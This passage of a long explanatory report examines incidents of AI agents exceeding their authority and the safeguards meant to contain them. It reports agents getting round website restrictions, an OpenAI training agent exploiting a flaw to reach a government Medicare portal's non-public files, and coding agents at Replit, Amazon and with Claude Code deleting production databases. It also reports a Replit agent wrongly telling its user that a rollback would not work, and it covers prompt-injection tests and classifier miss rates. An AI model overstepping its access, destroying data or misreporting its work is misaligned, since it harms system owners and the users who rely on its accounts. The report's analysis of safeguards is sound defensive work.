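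Anthropic says that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. This suggests that giving an agent an acceptable way to fail would be a simple precaution. An agent that can report "the data costs $50" has less reason to look for a way around the charge. But permission to fail is only another instruction, and Anthropic also found that some of its training environments rewarded models for getting around restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is removing or fixing those environments.

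Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Previously it had done this only for cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. It has dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted what Claude's web tools can do. In Anthropic's tests, new automated checks blocked every reported case. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next workaround may look different.

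The cutoff complicates testing for Anthropic, because developers commonly compare models on public web search tests that use the live internet by default. A model that works from stored pages can't submit a real form, but it also doesn't encounter the changing pages, errors and dead links that customers' agents face. Search Engine Journal says that Anthropic's report announced no changes to web access in its products for customers. Customers would lose much more from such a cutoff, since a research agent limited to stored pages couldn't report this morning's news.

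### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, in OpenAI's most serious case of this kind, an agent researching public medical spending in Australia gained access to non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, this happened during a training exercise in which models learned to answer questions about Australian health data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

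The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia. Australian officials said the portal denied its request and the agent found a way around the restriction. OpenAI's security team told Services Australia in an email that the model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The agent did not need an account or a password.

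Through this flaw, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, so an agent with a research task had changed a government computer. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or deleted anything. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records.

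OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia has since worked to fix the flaw and make its systems more secure, and the government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

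Several of the usual limits would have done little here. Withholding passwords would not have helped, because the agent had none. A list of approved websites would probably have included the Medicare portal, because it was an obvious source for the question. Blocking form submissions might have worked, depending on how the portal received its instructions, but could also have blocked ordinary requests for statistics. Checking the content of each request would have been more likely to work, because a server command looks different from a query about medical spending. Giving the agent only stored copies of the portal's public pages would have removed the risk, but the agent could not have looked up figures that nobody had saved.

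Meta's research assistant would not have avoided these problems either, because its sandbox protects the user's private data, and the people at risk in these cases owned the websites that the agents visited. A developer who adopts the Rule of Two still has to decide which forms an agent may submit and how it should respond when a site refuses a request.

### Review before or after the request

Both companies found these incidents long after they happened. OpenAI had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". On the day Anthropic published its report, the Trump administration said that AI companies must notify affected parties of such incidents, but according to PJ Media it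 did not specify a penalty.

Reviewing old transcripts can reveal what an agent did, but it can't undo a form submission. Someone can instead approve each submission before the agent sends it. For a person using a research agent, this can take little time. If the agent opens 200 pages and wants to submit three forms, checking each form for 20 seconds takes one minute, while checking every page for five seconds would take nearly 17 minutes. Requiring approval only for forms would probably have stopped the police tip, because anyone who read it would have seen that the model had invented a witness. It might not have stopped the Medicare breach if the screen showed only a request to a statistics portal.

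A developer that trains agents can't review forms this way. OpenAI's search for incidents covered billions of training and evaluation runs. At 20 seconds per run, a single reviewer would need more than 600 years without a break to check one billion. Training at this scale needs automated checks or an environment where the agent can't reach a real website.

### An agent that proposes experiments

The division between proposing and acting is clearer in scientific research, because many experiments need someone to handle cells or chemicals. In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described Robin, a system of several agents that searches the scientific literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results, while people do the laboratory work.

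FutureHouse asked Robin to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and proposed drugs that might do this. Scientists tested drugs from its list on cells in the laboratory and gave Robin the data. Robin analysed the data and proposed further tests, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. Ripasudil increased the cells' clearing activity, but a result in cultured cells doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

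According to FutureHouse, a small team went from the first idea for Robin to submitting a paper in two and a half months. That figure includes building the system and doesn't show how long Robin spent waiting for people. Waiting for approval probably adds little time to work of this kind. If an experiment takes ten days and a scientist needs one day to review the plan, the review adds 10% to each round. It also lets the scientist reject a test that would waste expensive materials or create a hazard.

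The same review would delay work much more in an automated laboratory. If a robot can finish an experiment in an hour but a scientist approves only one plan each morning, the robot is idle for 23 hours a day. The scientist could approve 24 experiments at once, but then the agent couldn't use the result of the first to design the second. The scientist might do better to approve a range of safe materials and quantities and let the agent choose experiments within it. The laboratory would have to enforce that range itself, especially if it takes orders online, because an agent with an unrestricted browser could then order an experiment by submitting a form.

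## Coding agents with access to production systems

Software companies usually keep at least two copies of a program. Customers use the production copy, which holds their real data, while developers test changes on a development copy, where mistakes do little harm. A coding agent writes code and runs commands, some of which can delete files or whole databases, so the harm it can do depends heavily on which copy it can reach. In 2025, two incidents involving agents made by Replit and Amazon showed what can happen when a company gives an agent access to production.

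### Replit: one database for test and live data

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app for the community. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to an account SaaStr published.

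At the time, Replit apps used a single database for testing and live data. The agent's permission to change test records therefore also let it delete real ones, which SaaStr had never suspected.

Lemkin had tried to limit the agent himself by declaring a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his was only an instruction, like Yue's request that OpenClaw wait before deleting her emails.

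When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. This explanation deserves little weight, because a model can write a plausible reason for an action whether or not it is the real one. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes, and doubted that such a hastily built project should be called "production". The lasting harm seems to have been small, thanks to the backups rather than any limit on the agent.

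Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. It also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

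Replit's agent currently cannot modify the production database. It can read live data through a read replica, which is an up-to-date, read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit then flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. An agent could still propose deleting a column of customer addresses, and a user who approved this without understanding the warning would lose the addresses. The restriction covers only Replit's own production databases, and some apps keep their data with another provider.

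### Kiro and Amazon's explanation

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In December, engineers let Kiro work on a problem in a live system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the incident only to mid-December.

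Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). In this incident, it had the permissions of the engineer who ran it, and that engineer had more access than Amazon expected. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, so the agent went ahead without it.

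Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted the company about it. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Amazon gave no details of the repair. Afterwards it trained staff and required peer review for production access.

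Documents for an internal Amazon meeting in March 2026 originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

The dispute over blame for the Kiro incident does little to weaken the case for limiting access. If Amazon is entirely right, an engineer had a role with more access than the job required, which OWASP calls an excessive permission and least privilege is meant to prevent. Amazon's remedy, peer review, limits production access whether a person or an agent uses it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, made the same point in TechTarget: "AI or not, that likely shouldn't have that much access without peer review."

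Whether an agent should have less access than the engineer who runs it depends partly on how likely each is to make a damaging mistake. Amazon is right that an engineer could have made the same mistake by hand, but the agent may have been more likely to make it. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years without considering deleting a live environment to fix a fault, while an agent with the same role might try it on the first day. If so, a check that isn't worthwhile for engineers could be worthwhile for agents. One outage can't establish this, and Amazon didn't compare error rates in its statement. Until those rates are known, giving the agent its own, narrower account is a fairly easy precaution.

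### A deletion that its owner watched

Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online courses, published a timeline of an accident he caused in February 2026. It appeared in his newsletter, alexeyondata, under the title *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the resources it manages.

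1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them apart, but sharing saved him $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing resources, Terraform began creating duplicates.
3. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
4. He then copied his old Terraform files to the new computer. Claude unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the course platform.
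5. Claude could not finish deleting the duplicates individually, so it ran "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file.

The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get their help quickly, he had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

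Grigorev blames himself. He saw Claude announce the command and let it run because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. He hadn't noticed that the state file had changed, so he had little chance of catching the mistake by watching the agent. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection in AWS and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

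Separating test and production environments offers little protection if a credential works in both. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that an agent on a routine task in a test environment had used a powerful access token to delete the production database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

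### An agent that can propose a change but not deploy it

In an example from its enterprise guide, OpenAI withholds production access from the start. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a code repository. The agent can read the code, run tests the company has approved, and submit its fix as a draft pull request, a proposed change that other developers can examine. It may not merge the change into the shared code or deploy it to production.

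OpenAI then supposes that a file in the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The model might follow them, but the repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent is not allowed to merge its own work. Limits on outgoing connections help contain anything that runs. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but OpenAI aims to contain the effect before it reaches production.

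This design also protects against honest mistakes. An agent like Lemkin's could have deleted only a test database. Grigorev's agent could have drafted the Terraform commands but would have had no credential to run them on the live platform.

However, the design has two weak points. Running tests means running code that the agent may have written, so the test environment must not contain a production credential. A reviewer can also merge a harmful change without reading it properly, and some companies deploy merged code automatically, without further review. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Although 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it.

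### An agent that keeps production access but reads less

Meta's guide to the Rule of Two takes almost the opposite approach with a hypothetical agent called the High-Velocity Internal Coder. The agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems and can change some production systems directly. Meta considers human approval a valuable extra defence, but says developers want to minimise interruptions so that the agent can work at scale. Meta therefore lets the agent keep its access to sensitive systems [B] and its ability to change them [C], but restricts the untrusted material it reads [A].

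The restriction relies on "author-lineage", which appears to mean tracing each piece of data back to the person who wrote it. An agent investigating why orders are failing, for example, could read code and notes by the company's engineers, but the filter would hold back a customer's complaint because an outsider could have hidden instructions in it. If the complaint contained a useful clue, an employee could review it and release it to the agent. People would then check a few doubtful documents instead of every action the agent takes.

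Tracing authorship may be difficult. Error logs often include text that customers typed, and an engineer who pastes a customer's complaint into an internal note may look like the complaint's author. But if the filter works, it stops injected instructions before the model reads them, and the agent can fix faults overnight without waiting for anyone.

The author filter doesn't prevent mistakes that start with trusted material. The state file that led Claude to delete the course platform was genuine, and Grigorev had supplied it himself. Lemkin's agent was working for its own user, and the reports on Kiro describe an engineer's task rather than an attack. Even a perfect filter would not have stopped any of these incidents, and Meta doesn't claim that the Rule of Two prevents such mistakes.

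A company that wants the speed of Meta's design therefore also has to limit what the agent can do in production. It could let the agent restart servers and change ordinary settings but deny it permission to delete a database. Deletion protection helps too, but Grigorev warns that someone can still switch it off from the command line, so the agent's account should not have permission to disable it.

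### What separation costs

The most obvious cost of a separate setup is running everything twice. For Grigorev this would have been only $10 a month, or $120 a year. If an accident like his does $6,000 of damage, a separate setup pays for itself by preventing one every 50 years. A company that spends $200,000 a month on its production system can't duplicate it so cheaply, and will probably use a smaller development copy.

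A smaller copy of a production system may not reveal the same faults, just as Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger the problem that lost her instruction. Copying real customer records makes the tests more realistic but gives more people and programs a chance to leak them. Replit's read replica lets the agent examine live data without changing it, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending that data elsewhere.

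Some duplication has other uses. Each night, Grigorev's software now restores the latest backup to a new database, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checks that the data is readable. It then stops the database, so he pays only for storage. This tests his backups and leaves him with a recent copy he can start if production fails.

Separation can also prolong an outage. Suppose a service fails at night and an agent quickly finds a fix, but the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to wake up, read it and apply it. Assume also that a wrong fix would add 13 hours, the length of the Kiro outage, and that the engineer catches 90% of wrong fixes, though a tired one might catch fewer. The review then shortens outages on average if more than about 1 fix in 47 is wrong. If fewer are wrong, letting the agent act alone restores service sooner on average.

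Companies can set different rules for different repairs. They could let an agent restart a server or roll a program back to its last working version, but require a person to approve anything that deletes data. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent increases in authority, so an engineer could also give the agent wider access during an outage and have it expire automatically, though someone would have to be awake to grant it.

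On ordinary days the delay comes from the review queue. If an agent opens 30 draft changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours, more than one engineer can do in a working day. Drafts then pile up, and the agent has to wait or build on changes that nobody has accepted. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that the volume of AI-written code may overwhelm human testers and lead them to rely on AI for help.

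Requiring senior engineers to review changes would lengthen the review queue, because there are fewer of them. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. A company could instead sort changes by their possible effect. Software could merge a spelling correction once it passes the tests, while a change that deletes customer data waits for an experienced engineer. The agent must not be able to edit the tests or the sorting rules, because it could then make a dangerous change look routine.

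## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's course platform, is the product with the best public evidence on how well approval steps work. Anthropic has published figures on how often users approve the agent's requests, how often paid testers stopped a dangerous command, and how an automated check handled the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it ran or paid for these studies and supplies the automated check. Independent researchers have studied some of the same questions, and their results are less one-sided.

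### The original design

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions a few exceptions for harmless commands, such as displaying a file's contents. If a developer asked the agent to fix a failing test, it might edit three files, run the tests four times and install a package, which would produce eight prompts. Software outside the model enforced each pause, so the agent couldn't skip one by forgetting an instruction, as Yue's agent apparently did.

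The permission prompts relied on the user's expertise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a typical user could read shell commands, the typed instructions that tell a computer to run programs or delete files. But expertise helps only when the user reads the prompt, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

To see fewer prompts, users could write an allow-rule, which lets any command that fits a pattern run without a prompt, or start the agent in a bypass mode that turned off almost every check. Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the name of the bypass setting and advised people to use it only in isolated environments.

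### How users behaved

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts, because if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Comparing prompts with plans is more informative. Claude Code can write a plan for a whole task and ask the user to accept it before work starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans. Some of the difference between the two rejection rates has nothing to do with safety, since a developer may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another design. Still, the difference suggests that users push back when they can tell what they are being asked to approve.

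Reviewers often can't tell from a command alone what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command, while plans and file comparisons give the reviewer much more information. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command whose effect depends on a file in the project. It deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so even a careful reviewer could approve deleting the source code.

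Many users had also turned off much of the checking. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

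These choices are not good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. They do suggest that users who can't understand prompts stop answering them, so that poor prompts and missing prompts cause trouble together.

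Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching the agent and interrupting it may be a better use of their attention than approving each action, but it works only if they notice the problem in time, and Grigorev did not.

### Replacing prompts with a sandbox

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can run commands without asking. The operating system enforces two boundaries:

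- Commands can change files only inside the project folder.
- Commands can connect only to approved servers, through a separate program that checks each destination.

Anthropic says that the sandbox needs both a network boundary and a file boundary. A hijacked agent could read a password file and send it out if there were no network boundary, or change the system's own files and escape from the sandbox if there were no file boundary. The restrictions also cover any program that a command starts, so a harmful instruction hidden in an innocent-looking script is also restricted.

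In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Most of the remaining prompts would concern something outside the sandbox's boundary, where a decision matters more. The figure counts interruptions and doesn't measure harm, and it comes from Anthropic's engineers, whose work may suit the sandbox unusually well. But the sandbox's protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it doesn't decline as the day goes on.

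The sandbox takes work to configure because someone has to approve each server that a project needs. Anthropic also concedes that tasks needing wider access to the network or the computer break the isolation. Inside the sandbox, an agent can still ruin the project folder or misuse any service it is allowed to reach. Grigorev's agent had to connect to AWS to do its job, so a sandbox that permitted the job would probably have permitted the deletion too.

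When a command needs something beyond the sandbox, Claude Code can also ask the user for permission, and a tired user may agree. Anthropic chose a stricter design for the version that runs on its own servers. The agent works in the sandbox, sensitive credentials stay outside it, and a separate program checks each code upload before adding the real credential. The agent therefore can't leak those credentials, whatever the user approves.

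### How Auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March, and it became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although scripted runs and a configuration for American health data still started with manual approval.

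An action goes through the following steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It sets aside the broadest allow-rules, such as one that permits any Python program.
2. Reading files and editing ordinary files in the project folder go ahead without further review.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests. In the March design, a quick first stage flagged anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions.
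4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts return.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to approve an action, and malicious text on a page can't reach it directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks context as a result. If the agent proposes to cancel job 123, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

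Anthropic now lists "terraform destroy", the command that deleted Grigorev's database, among the actions the classifier blocks by default. The classifier also considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but Anthropic warns that context compaction can remove the message that states a limit, as seems to have happened to Yue. A user who wants a guarantee has to write a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode.

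### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

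The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session and about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study suggests that having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have added little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the study didn't test this.

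The 13.6% may not match what happens in ordinary use. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, so they may have read less closely than people protecting their own work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session may also have more than one cause. Anthropic didn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

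The classifier's 89% needs similar caution, because the study used clearly dangerous commands. A real agent is more likely to propose something that would be fine in a slightly different situation. Anthropic also gave no rate of false denials for this study, so we can't tell how much legitimate work the classifier would have blocked at the same setting.

### Independent studies of human approval

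Two independent studies found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests were harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name looked right, and the problem was how the agent had made the file.

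With a plain prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests. This rose to 67.5% when they saw a log of the agent's earlier steps along with the user's original instructions. A fourth design put the same facts into a short statement of what the action would do, and volunteers using it stopped 75.8%. The difference between the log and the statement could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the more detailed ones. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8% with the statement.

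*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. That figure may understate their attention, because most of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have considered helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

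| Study | Reviewers | What they had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 harmful requests in 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 20 volunteers | 6 harmful requests in 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated effect | 20 volunteers | 6 harmful requests in 12 | 75.8% |
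| Yan, approval of every action | 34 paid participants | 7 unrequested actions in 18 | 59.6% |

The gap is most likely due to how often the requests were harmful. When half of them are, reviewers soon learn to look for trouble. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. If harmful requests are rarer still in real work, people may catch an even smaller share of them. The independent studies are therefore weak evidence about Claude Code's users, though they are good evidence that people can catch more harmful requests when they are alert and the prompt contains enough information.

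Yan's results also suggest that asking less often may not help. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the first group. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they usually approved when it did. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts could help more over a long working day.

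### What the catch rate does to the break-even test

In the invoice example in the first section, a reviewer who caught 90% of harmful payments saved an average of $1.80 per payment, at a cost of $0.50. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review saves $0.27, so the company loses an average of $0.23 per payment reviewed. At the 5% rate that testers reached late in a session, the review saves $0.10.

| Catch rate | Average loss avoided per payment | Cost of a 30-second review |
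|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed) | $1.80 | $0.50 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $0.27 | $0.50 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

A person who approves by reflex, however, takes far less than 30 seconds. Even if review prevents only 13.6% of the expected loss, it is worthwhile when it takes less than about 16 seconds, and a quick click is well under that. The prompts may therefore be worth the little time they take but still give poor protection. Because 86% of the expected loss remains, a company would be making a serious mistake by relying on them for safety.

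The 13.6% figure may not carry over to payments or email. A payments clerk can compare an invoice with a purchase order, and checking is part of the job. Someone reviewing a drafted email usually knows the recipient and handles dozens of messages a day rather than hundreds of commands. Either could do much better than the testers, or worse if the drafts are nearly always right. A company could measure this by adding a few harmless test cases to its own queue and counting how many its reviewers stop.

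### How often the classifier is wrong

According to Anthropic's engineering account from March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign actions among 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. It missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The second sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

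When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the classifier blocks few benign actions. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The classifier would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 benign ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. These mistakes are usually minor, because the agent only has to retry once and no person has to step in. The classifier uses two stages to limit them. According to Anthropic, the cautious first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of benign actions.

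In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted something that only looked like the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of ambiguity in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its scope was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because the agent could often get the same result by editing a file in the project folder, and the classifier doesn't review those edits. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

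The researchers acknowledge that they chose unusually hard cases. They also tested the version from spring 2026, before Anthropic's later improvements, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. The figures do show that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user states the task. A developer who writes "delete the three branches I created today" probably gets much better protection than one who writes "tidy up the branches".

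The results for deliberate attacks vary just as widely. Anthropic reports that a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research led to changes that cut the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against its newest models in Auto mode. Even with the permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models and Auto mode could add little. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that his own attacks succeeded in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean an attack is impossible.

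One way to reduce these errors is to judge a command by its effects. Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then reviews a short report of what changed, and the system keeps or discards the result. On tasks that hid the harm inside a script or tool, the system let harm through 7.8% of the time, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks. The comparison included Auto mode, but with another company's model as its classifier, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's version. The method also can't test in advance actions that take effect outside the copy, such as sending an email or changing a live database.

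### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode, and some turn Auto mode off for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto says he switches it off and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when human approval works well.

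The same problem affects Anthropic's main productivity claim, that Auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. At the time, these users had chosen to turn the mode on. Developers who use the agent heavily are more likely to want fewer interruptions, and they would probably ship more code in any mode. A fair test would assign the mode at random or compare the same developers before and after the August change. More pull requests also lengthen the review queue. In the previous section's example, a 25% increase would add two and a half hours to ten hours of daily reviews.

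Some gain is still likely. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, and at that speed 200 prompts would take a developer about 27 minutes. Waiting can waste more time than answering, since the agent stops at the first prompt whenever the developer is away. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. With manual approval, the agent might have stopped within minutes. At Gusto, about 90% of sessions ran without a block.

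### Which actions still need a person

When Anthropic announced Auto mode as the new default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it had written that Auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems, and that someone who already checked every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier.

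The customers in Vorwerck's article set similar limits, and some extend them to communication. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set Auto mode not to approve emails and other messages to people. Kai Zhou of Nuro uses Auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic selected these customers for a favourable article, so their decision to keep some approvals is more persuasive than their praise.

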